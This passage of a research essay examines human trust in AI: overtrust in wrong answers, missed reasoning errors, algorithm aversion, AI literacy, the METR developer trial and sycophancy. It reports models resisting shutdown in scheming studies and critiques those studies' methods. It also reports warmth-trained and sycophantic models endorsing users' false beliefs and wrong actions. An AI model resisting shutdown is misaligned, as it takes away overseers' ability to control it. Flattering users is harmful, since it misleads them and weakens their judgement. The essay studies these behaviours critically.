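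Participants with the AI answered more questions than those without it, but gave only about a third as many correct answers. So the advice must have filled gaps and also replaced correct answers that people would otherwise have given, from memory or by a lucky guess. That result is harder to excuse, because a person who half remembers a film has some evidence that the AI's answer is wrong. Many participants seem to have given that evidence too little weight.

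### Mistakes that readers miss

People can't lose trust over a mistake they don't notice. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators got worse at recognising chatbots' errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. Readers might notice more errors if they could see how a model reached its answer, and many models now write out their reasoning step by step (a chain of thought).

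Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with 800 people. Each saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's verdict and reasoning on whether what happened was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

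| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About six in ten readers missed the omissions, and their trust was only slightly lower than that of people who read sound reasoning. Park and colleagues conclude that readers keep trusting flawed reasoning. But even for sound reasoning, the average trust rating was below 4, the middle of the scale, so readers were somewhat distrustful throughout. Some may also have noticed a missing step and still answered "no", because an argument can leave something out without saying anything false.

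Readers' trust correlated much more strongly with agreeing with the verdict (0.82) than with finding an error (−0.45). That may be because people relax once a conclusion suits them, but spotting an error could equally well lower both agreement and trust. A confident tone, with phrases such as "without doubt", made readers less likely to report an error but didn't change their trust.

Almost everyone has some view on a moral question and can use it as a rough check on the model's answer. The tenant had no view on how long landlords have to return deposits, so he couldn't check the model's answer of thirty days even in this way.

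### When it makes sense to follow every wrong answer

Following an AI's wrong answers doesn't necessarily show that a person trusts it too much. Suppose an AI answers 90 per cent of a user's questions correctly, she would get 60 per cent right herself, and she can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. If she always follows it, she gets 90 of every 100 questions right. If she rejects a fifth of its answers at random and uses her own, she gets 84 right, 72 from the AI and 12 by herself. Her best policy is to follow it every time, including the ten times it is wrong. A researcher who looked only at those ten answers would conclude that she trusted it too much.

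She can do better only if she rejects its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Let $p$ be the AI's accuracy and $q$ her own. Let $h$ be the share of its wrong answers that she rejects, and $f$ the share of its right answers. She gains when she rejects a wrong answer and her own is right, and loses when she rejects a right answer and her own is wrong. Rejecting answers therefore pays if

$$(1-p)\,h\,q > p\,f\,(1-q), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{h}{f} > \frac{p\,(1-q)}{(1-p)\,q}$$

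With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, the right-hand side is 6, so she would have to reject wrong answers at more than six times the rate she rejects right ones for her doubts to improve her accuracy. The formula assumes that she is equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong. In practice, she will often get the same questions wrong as the AI, and then she needs to be even more selective.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people favoured a right answer over a wrong one only about six times in ten. Readers in a study of moral reasoning did better, but they reported errors only 4.5 times as often when the reasoning contradicted itself as when it was sound, and 2.5 times as often when a step was missing. If people were no better than this at telling a 90 per cent accurate AI's right answers from its wrong ones, acting on their doubts would make them less accurate.

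The same test leads to a different conclusion for Shaw and Nave's first experiment. Participants rejected 20.2 per cent of the AI's wrong answers and 7.3 per cent of its right ones, a ratio of 2.8. The AI was right about half the time and they were right 46 per cent of the time alone, so the ratio needed was only about 1.2. Participants distinguished wrong answers from right ones well enough to gain by rejecting more. But if the AI had been right 90 per cent of the time, the ratio needed would have been almost 11, and they would already have been rejecting too many. Participants who had found ChatGPT reliable before had reason to think the AI was that accurate.

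The rewarded participants in the third experiment had less excuse for trusting the AI. They could see their results, and they solved 64 per cent of the puzzles alone, compared with the AI's 50 per cent, so they were better off without it unless they could pick out its good answers. Yet they followed 58 per cent of the wrong answers they received. This is the clearest sign of overtrust in these experiments, though after six or so puzzles even an attentive person would have had only a vague idea of how often the AI failed.

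Following an AI blindly makes more sense as it improves. If the AI were right 98 per cent of the time and the user still 60 per cent, she would have to reject wrong answers at about 33 times the rate of right ones just to match the accuracy of always accepting its answers. The AI would make fewer mistakes, but she would be even less likely to catch them.

The tenant could also look the answer up. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the chatbot's thirty-day limit is wrong, and a wrong deadline could cost him £300, he stands to lose £30 on average by not checking. Finding the correct limit might take him five minutes. Sending the letter without checking may therefore be a mistake, even if he is right to trust the chatbot's answer over his own guess.

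### When people see the mistake

Older research suggests that people quickly abandon a machine once they see it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, usually their own. In one task, they used application files to forecast how well business students would do, and they earned more if the forecaster they chose was accurate. Even people who had watched the model beat the human became less willing to choose it, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a human who had made the same mistake.

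The people in these experiments did not give the more accurate forecaster the benefit of the doubt, at a cost to themselves. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues offer a possible reason why the same mistake would count more against a machine. They gave people scenarios that ended well or badly, with a person acting in one version and a machine in the other. People tended to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town, and a politician or an algorithm takes a risk in the hope of saving everyone. When the gamble failed, people judged the algorithm more harshly, apparently because they could give the politician some credit for trying to save everyone.

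De Visser and colleagues (2016) found in *Almost Human* that people can be more lenient toward a machine that seems human. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a person, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more humanlike, especially when participants were more uncertain. These differences mostly disappeared when the advisers tried to repair trust as a person would.

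These findings are consistent with each other if people see machines as ranging from plainly mechanical to nearly human. A forecasting formula has no apparent intentions, so its mistake is just a bad result. A chatbot that sounds as if it wants to help may seem to have made an honest mistake, which people forgive more easily. If so, believing that a chatbot means well would matter most after it has failed. None of these studies tested this directly. De Visser and colleagues varied how human the adviser seemed, not whether it seemed to mean well, and a humanlike adviser could just as easily seem deceitful.

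Trust in language models falls after a visible error. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people read a model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with a mistake on the third. Their trust dropped immediately, then recovered, quickly at first and then more slowly. It recovered the same way whether the system showed confidence scores, explained what it could do or let users give feedback.

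A person who only kept count would show much the same pattern. After the mistake, the model has been right on two questions out of three, or 67 per cent. If it makes no more mistakes, its record is 80 per cent after five questions, 90 per cent after ten and 95 per cent after twenty. A late mistake changes the percentage much less. Someone who has checked fifty answers and found 45 right would lower her estimate from 90 to 88 per cent after one more mistake. So people who hardly react to a chatbot's latest mistake may already have taken its earlier ones into account.

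*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT's hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements. Of the respondents, 49 per cent said that such experiences had not changed their trust, 20 per cent reported a minor drop and 31 per cent a significant one. Unchanged trust does not necessarily mean high trust, because some respondents said they had been sceptical from the start. Most respondents (82 per cent) already knew that chatbots hallucinate.

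Ryser and colleagues found that only 11 per cent of respondents described deliberately adjusting their trust to what was at stake. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70 to 80 per cent when the answer had to be correct. A chatbot doesn't become less accurate because the question matters, but this is a reasonable rule for deciding when to check its answers. The tenant should have looked up his deadline for the same reason.

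The survey probably understates how much trust people lose. Only five of the respondents had never used a language model. People who had given up on chatbots after a bad mistake had less reason to fill in a questionnaire about using them. Roughly a third of users said they had never seen a hallucination or weren't sure, so trust sometimes stayed the same because people hadn't noticed a mistake. A few people lost trust during the survey, when they were shown an example of a hallucination.

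### When looking for problems raises trust

People can come to trust a chatbot more after looking for problems with it. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to find out whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. The participants held 551 conversations with it on topics they chose. They often failed to find the problems they expected, and on the whole they considered the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found anything wrong. This suggests that overlooking mistakes doesn't fully explain why people trust chatbots.

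According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, many participants treated a session of trick questions as a personal audit and took the chatbot's success as a sign that it was reliable. If such a test is weak, passing it justifies only slightly more trust. Suppose an amateur's questions would expose a serious bias one time in five. She would find nothing in 80 per cent of sessions with a biased chatbot and in every session with an unbiased one. If she started out thinking bias was as likely as not, finding nothing should raise her estimate of the chance that the chatbot is unbiased from 50 to about 56 per cent.

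This can't explain why trust also rose among people who did find problems. They may have expected worse, or been impressed by how useful the chatbot was in other ways. Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that users based their trust on performance and usefulness, and tended to treat the chatbot's outputs as deliberate and reasoned. On that view, a biased reply could pass for a considered opinion. Participants who trusted the chatbot more at the outset were also less likely to flag problems, so they gathered less evidence against it.

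### Why the findings differ

One obvious difference between the studies of algorithm aversion and the studies of chatbots is whether people could see the mistakes. People can compare a forecast with what happened. They could not check the answers to the film questions or the moral reasoning in this way, and a user probing for bias has to decide for herself what counts as biased. When Shaw and Nave told people whether each answer was right, they rejected the AI's wrong answers twice as often, although the reward may have helped. Whether people could see the mistakes is therefore the most likely explanation for much of the difference in results, though it fits less well with the participants who found problems and still trusted the chatbot more.

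People in the forecasting experiments also had to choose between the algorithm and an alternative, usually their own forecast. Chatbot users rarely face that choice. They can rephrase the question, ask again or keep only the parts of the answer that look right. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to the original experiments, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could modify its forecasts. Users can modify almost everything a chatbot writes, which could explain much of their patience with wrong answers.

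Conversation may also help an AI keep people's trust. A chatbot can explain its advice and acknowledge its mistakes, whereas the forecasting model in the older experiments gave only numbers. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a study in which people estimated quantities with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation, or when they could ask for one, than when they saw only a number. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people built LEGO cars with guidance from a chat-based assistant, and trusted it more if it told them about its mistakes than if it didn't.

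A direct test would have to vary whether people see the adviser's mistakes separately from how it replies. Researchers could give everyone an adviser with the same record of mistakes, show half the participants the correct answers, and have the adviser reply to half of each group with a bare number and to the rest in friendly prose. If seeing the mistakes matters most, trust should fall among participants who see the correct answers, whichever style of reply they get. But people should keep using the friendly adviser even when they know how often it fails if the style of reply matters most.

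Whether people keep trusting an AI after a mistake can also depend on what they blame for it. If the landlord writes back that the limit is fourteen days, contradicting the chatbot, the tenant may blame the way he worded his question and keep trusting the chatbot as much as before.

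## Are early adopters more trusting, and does experience correct them?

The sociologist Everett Rogers gave the term "early adopter" its technical meaning in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He sorted people by how soon they take up an innovation, assuming that adoption times roughly follow a bell curve. People more than two standard deviations ahead of the average are innovators, who make up about 2.5 per cent of the total. The next 13.5 per cent are early adopters. The rest, in order, are the early majority (34 per cent), the late majority (34 per cent) and the laggards (16 per cent).

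Rogers's adopter categories depend only on when people adopt a technology, so early adopters aren't more trusting by definition. He did think people who adopt early tend to be better educated, more favourable to change and better able to cope with uncertainty. Their optimism might make them trust a new technology too readily, and people who expect it to fail seldom take it up early. But their knowledge might protect them, and they have had the most time to see the technology go wrong.

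Trying a technology also takes less trust than depending on it. A sceptic can open a free chatbot just to look for its faults. She risks more with an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or sending emails, and may do damage before she can check its work. Early use of an agent is therefore better evidence of trust than early use of a chatbot.

By 2024, when Godin wrote that millions of people were joining the early adopters, AI tools were already too common among programmers for the term to fit. In the 2023 edition of the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 44 per cent of developers used such tools, according to the site's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). The early adopters of 2026 are mainly people who hand whole tasks to agents, and even that is now common among programmers. The Decoder's *Developers rely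 on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 14 per cent of developers used agents daily in 2025. By mid-2026, 68 per cent of professional developers surveyed by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, did so, according to the Japanese trade site @IT's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地 プロフェッショナル開発者1万5000人に聞いた* (2026). These two surveys reached different people, so they give only a rough idea of the growth.

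### Less knowledge, more enthusiasm

The seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) mostly found that people who know less about AI want to use it more. When the researchers asked 301 people online, 64 per cent predicted the opposite. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

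Tully and colleagues use "AI literacy" to mean what people actually know about AI, rather than what they think they know, and "receptivity" to mean people's inclination to use it.

| Study | Sample | Measure of literacy | Measure of receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Index of AI jobs, courses and programming activity | Agreement with four favourable statements about AI |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | 25-question test | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments |
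| 3 | 401 online workers | 17-question test | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool over six months |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | 25-question test | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | 17-question test | Readiness to adopt AI products |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | 25-question test | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks |
| 7 | 1,006 online participants | 17-question test | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks |

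In the study of undergraduates, the scale ran from 1 (would not use the chatbot) to 5 (would submit its work as written). A 4 meant letting the chatbot write the assignment but checking its facts first, so a student who chose 5 was giving it the benefit of the doubt. Each additional correct answer on the literacy test went with a rating 0.05 lower, so students with ten more correct answers gave ratings half a point lower on average.

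Countries showed the same pattern. When one country had twice the literacy score of another, about six percentage points fewer of its people agreed with the favourable statements, or about four after adjusting for life expectancy, education and income. The result also held for one statement taken by itself, that the respondent trusted companies using AI as much as other companies. But the literacy score largely reflects how many AI specialists a country has, which is a poor guide to what the respondents knew.

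Tully and colleagues think that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. If a program predicts how funny a joke is, someone who knows little about AI may suppose that it has a sense of humour and be awed by it. Someone who knows about pattern matching has an ordinary explanation. The theory implies that the link between knowing less and favouring AI should weaken when a task doesn't seem to need human qualities. In the last study, the link reversed for those tasks. People who knew more were more inclined than others to choose AI for them, and less inclined to choose it for tasks that seem to need human qualities.

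Careless answers could produce part of this pattern. People who click at random do badly on a knowledge test and score near the middle of a rating scale, so they look unusually keen on AI when most people give low ratings and unusually reluctant when most give high ones. In the study of undergraduates, 42 per cent failed an attention check. But the result held without those students, and random clicking can't explain the differences between countries.

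People can also want to use AI without thinking it is right. In the study of readiness to adopt AI products, people with less knowledge thought AI was less capable and feared it more, yet were slightly more interested in using it. This matters for factual advice because people in the quiz by Colombatto and colleagues followed ChatGPT more when they thought it was intelligent. Someone who knows little about AI may love having it write a poem but be no readier than anyone else to accept its answer about a rental deposit. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) raises the possibility that marketing AI as magic makes consumers overestimate it. That could happen, but in this research the people who found AI most magical weren't the ones who rated its abilities highest.

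All these results are correlations. Tully and colleagues suggest that efforts to demystify AI may reduce its appeal, but they didn't teach anyone about AI and then see whether it appealed to them less.

### What frequent users report

In surveys of programmers, frequent users of AI are more positive about it. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of respondents viewed AI at least somewhat favourably, compared with 71 per cent of daily users. In a smaller survey, described in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47 per cent of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38 per cent of daily users.

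This doesn't necessarily conflict with the research on AI literacy, because using a chatbot every day doesn't teach people how it works. People can also view AI favourably without trusting it. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87 per cent of respondents had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But the two surveys offered different answer options, and the 2026 total includes everyone who trusts AI under some condition.

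| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Programmers who trust AI code only when they can easily verify it are hardly giving AI the benefit of the doubt. On these figures, the 6.6 per cent who trust AI with important decisions are the most likely to be doing so. However, anyone can take part in the survey, and Our World in Data notes that respondents are not a random sample of developers. People who are enthusiastic or angry about AI may be more likely to answer.

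Programmers may also check less than such answers imply. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports a survey by Sonar of more than 1,100 developers. In it, 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before adding it to their project. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has an interest in publicising that gap, but the gap is plausible because checking is tedious.

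Surveys of the general public give mixed results. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two-thirds used AI regularly, and 46 per cent were willing to trust it. People in emerging economies reported both more trust in AI and more knowledge of it than those in advanced economies. But Tully and colleagues found more enthusiasm where their index of expertise was lower. Both findings can be true if how much people feel they know about AI doesn't always match how much they do know.

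Experts are a better test of the effect of knowledge, and they tend to be optimistic about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. However, people who think a technology will do harm are less likely to make a career of it, and someone can be optimistic about the next twenty years without trusting today's chatbots.

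Experience of the task has a different effect from experience of AI. In another JetBrains report, summarised in *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) by the Chinese news site IT之家, 60 per cent of developers with one or two years' experience rated AI's solutions above their own, compared with 47 per cent of those with sixteen years or more. The beginners aren't necessarily too trusting. They presumably write worse code than veterans, so the same AI code may be better than theirs but worse than a veteran's.

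### Sixteen developers who thought they were faster

None of these surveys compares what users believe AI does for them with what it actually does. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems. They paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to continue their work on large open-source projects, where they had worked for an average of five years. Nearly all had used language models before, many for dozens or hundreds of hours, but fewer than half had used Cursor, the AI code editor they mainly used in the trial.

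The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average. One participant wrote on domenic.me about submitting 19 of them, including an update to the code that interprets web addresses. For each task, the developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose models that were among the best in early 2025.

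The researchers compared completion times as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

with an adjustment for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be. A negative value means that AI saved time. The table includes the results of METR's follow-up study, with confidence intervals (roughly, the values compatible with the data) in brackets.

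| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured, February to June 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Follow-up from August 2025, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Follow-up from August 2025, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

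Work that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and the developers afterwards thought it had taken 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because there were so few participants. But even the most favourable end of the confidence interval is a slight slowdown, so their estimate was too optimistic.

Their forecast was reasonable at the time. Becker and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI sped up simple programming tasks by 21 and 56 per cent. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, described in Libnanews' *Developers* (2026), developers using an AI assistant completed about 26 per cent more tasks. But even after doing the work, the developers who made the forecast had moved their average estimate by only four percentage points, when it needed to move by 43.

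The developers may have learned so little because they never did the same task both with and without AI. Each completed about fifteen tasks, roughly half of them with AI. A programmer who spends two hours on a bug with an AI tool has to guess how long it would have taken without it, and she may guess too high if the work felt easier. The developers also had no reason to keep a running comparison of the two groups of tasks, which is how the researchers detected the slowdown. Shaw and Nave's participants, by contrast, became more discerning when they had both rewards and feedback.

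### When the tools improved

In its follow-up, METR (2026) recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The estimates now pointed to a speedup, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the study often missed the developers and tasks that would benefit most from AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

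Timing had also become harder, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy and it wasn't clear how many minutes to count. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) is more definite about the direction, and attributes a material speedup to newer models. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, wrongly describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, when it went from 19 per cent slower to 18 per cent faster.

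A developer who has believed since early 2025 that AI saves her a fifth of her time was therefore probably wrong then and may be about right now, even though experience hasn't corrected her. The slowdown was measured with older tools on a particular kind of work, but it is still relevant that skilled people could use a tool for weeks and misjudge whether it helped.

They may still misjudge how much AI helps. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast. Their median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR separates speed from value because people may use AI to quickly do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building a dashboard nobody needs.

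People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains in value. Practice may make people better at using AI, people who benefit from it may use it more, or enthusiasts may exaggerate. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, so they may have corrected for the tendency to overestimate, or corrected too much. They also do different work from the other respondents. METR weakly favors the view that knowing about the trial made its staff's answers more accurate. If so, learning how users misjudge AI may help people more than learning how AI works.

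Even an attentive user can miss problems that AI creates for other people. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. Individual output had risen, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster. A programmer who finishes early and leaves a colleague to find the mistakes will honestly report that AI saved her time.

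### Do people who know more about AI judge themselves better?

One experiment suggests that knowing more about AI may not help people judge how well they perform with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from law school admission tests with ChatGPT's help and estimate how many they had got right. Participants scored about three points higher than people who had solved the same problems without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

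Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves. People who overrate their knowledge of AI may overrate their test scores too, which would produce the same result even if real knowledge helped. The study also didn't assign anyone to learn about AI, so it can't show that learning made people's judgement worse. A better experiment would give half the participants a course on how language models work and fail, check what they had learned, and then compare how well both halves estimate their test scores.

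### Selection or learning?

Suppose 100 people try an agent and half of them trust it. A year later, 40 of those 50 still use it, along with 20 of the 50 who didn't trust it. Nobody has changed their mind, but the share of users who trust the agent has risen from 50 to 67 per cent because more of the sceptics left. A survey of current users would make it look as if experience builds trust.

Selection could explain the difference between daily and weekly users in Stack Overflow's surveys, as well as the larger gains that experienced users reported to METR. It occurred in METR's follow-up, where some of the developers who expected most from AI would no longer take part in a study that sometimes barred them from using it. Rising favourability from one year to the next could also reflect a change in who responded, since each yearly survey reaches a different set of volunteers.

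Researchers have to follow the same people over time to measure learning. In its trial, METR asked developers for forecasts and, a few months later, for an estimate, and found little correction. The ten developers who returned for the follow-up give a longer record of working speed, but the tools changed between the studies, so their improvement can't be attributed to practice alone.

Respondents to METR's survey estimated the gain from AI as 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. But they gave all three answers at once, so the 2025 figure relies on memory and the 2027 figure is a forecast. METR wants to survey the same people again, and could then compare their forecast with what they report in 2027. Both would be self-reports, unless METR also timed their work.

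## When is it a mistake to attribute intentions to an AI, and what harm follows?

A programmer can test whether AI makes her faster by timing her work with and without it, but she has no comparable way to test whether it wants to help her. Researchers disagree about what would make the belief that an AI wants to help true.

Dennett holds that attributing beliefs and goals to a system is justified if doing so reliably predicts what the system does. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, doubt that a chatbot has a self stable enough to hold beliefs and goals. A language model continues the text it is given, so if that text opens by describing a helpful assistant, the model plays that character. The conversation can then change the character. If a user steers it toward a love story, the model may produce the lines of a rejected lover, because such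 lines are common in its training text.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. Someone asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it from yes-or-no answers. When he gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if he makes it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits just as well. A person who had picked an object at the start would name the same one each time. (A chatbot could do so too if it wrote its choice down where the player couldn't see it.)

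Their account concerns models before developers train them on feedback, and they say it is unclear how well the account applies afterwards. That training now gives a commercial chatbot much the same character in millions of conversations. If an actor stayed in one role wherever he went, we could predict his behaviour from the role even though he was acting. So the disagreement with Dennett is partly a factual one about how stable the role is.

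Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn AI researchers about the same mistake in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", people took this as evidence that she could combine words. Herb Terrace, who had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, later reviewed recordings of every session and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the signs.

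Summerfield and colleagues argue that many scheming studies rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions and never specify what would count as scheming. In some studies, researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs, then tell it to shut down, and report that it sometimes resists. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone. They add that we can't predict how an actor will behave off stage from his convincing performance as a gangster. They don't dismiss the possibility of scheming, and say they want better methods because the risk is serious.

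These arguments suggest testing whether the intention someone ascribes to a system today predicts what it will do in a new situation better than a more mundane explanation would. The tenant thinks his chatbot is trying to help him, but it may just support whoever is typing, and the sympathetic reply he got fits both explanations. He could start a new conversation, pose as the landlord and ask for help with keeping the deposit. If the chatbot backs the landlord just as warmly, it was never on the tenant's side. If it gives both of them the same account of the law, he has some reason to expect fair treatment next time, although he still won't know whether it feels anything.

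### Reading goodwill into a warm tone

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define a model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads users to infer positive intent. To test whether making a model warmer changes more than its tone, they had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the meaning and facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with verifiable answers.

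| Questions | Rise in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| Average effect, adjusted for task and model | 7.4 |
| User also expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User also expresses admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| User also states a wrong belief | 11.0 |

The original models were wrong on 4 to 35 per cent of the questions, depending on the task, so an average rise of 7.4 points is large. (The abstract gives a higher figure, 10 to 30 points.) In Ibrahim and colleagues' example, a user writes that he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one says it is sorry he feels that way and agrees that the Earth is flat.

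Any training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept nearly all their ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

The experiment shows that a developer can make a chatbot seem better disposed toward people while making it more likely to mislead them. It doesn't show that the friendlier of two chatbots is the less accurate one, because commercial developers can train a model for warmth and accuracy together, and because the result depends partly on what counts as warmth. The warm style included validating language as well as empathy and informal wording, and a model that learns to validate people's feelings may easily go on to validate their opinions.

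An AI's agreement may do more harm than its tone. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed the actions users described 49 per cent more often, on average, than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

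Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments to see how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a reply that took their side or one that didn't. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The table compares participants who got sycophantic replies with those who didn't.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
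|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither a warm, humanlike style nor the label made a significant difference to either judgement. Agreement changed people's minds even when the reply sounded like a machine. People also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the models that wrote them more and were more inclined to use those models again. In the experiment with labels, sycophancy had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

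The comparison group got replies that disagreed with them, so part of the difference may come from the benefit of criticism rather than the harm of flattery. A third group with no adviser would separate the two effects. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions immediately afterwards, and people who say they won't apologise sometimes do so the next day.

People don't seem to want endless flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants held discussions with an AI in its ordinary form, an objective form or one of two sycophantic forms. On average, they trusted the ordinary form most (4.26), so making the AI more sycophantic did not increase trust. They trusted the objective form less (3.73) and rated it lowest for respect. A developer who relies on users' ratings would have little reason to make such a chatbot more flattering, and even less to make it more candid.

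Agreement is persuasive partly because it looks like independent evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how it can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a user favours hypothesis $h^*$ over a rival $h$, and the chatbot gives her an example $d$. She should multiply her odds on $h^*$ by the likelihood ratio, $p(d \mid h^*)/p(d \mid h)$. This works if the example comes from the world. But a sycophantic chatbot picks examples that are likely under $h^*$, because she seems to want them. The ratio will then usually exceed one, making her more confident in $h^*$ whether or not it is true.

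For instance, suppose a hidden rule allows any three even numbers up to 100, but she suspects it allows only consecutive ones, such as 8, 10, 12. Her guess allows 48 sequences, and the real rule allows 125,000. If she starts out thinking the two rules equally likely and treats 8, 10, 12 as a random example, the odds for her wrong guess rise to about 2,600 to one. A random example from the real rule, such as 4, 62, 18, would almost certainly have refuted her guess.

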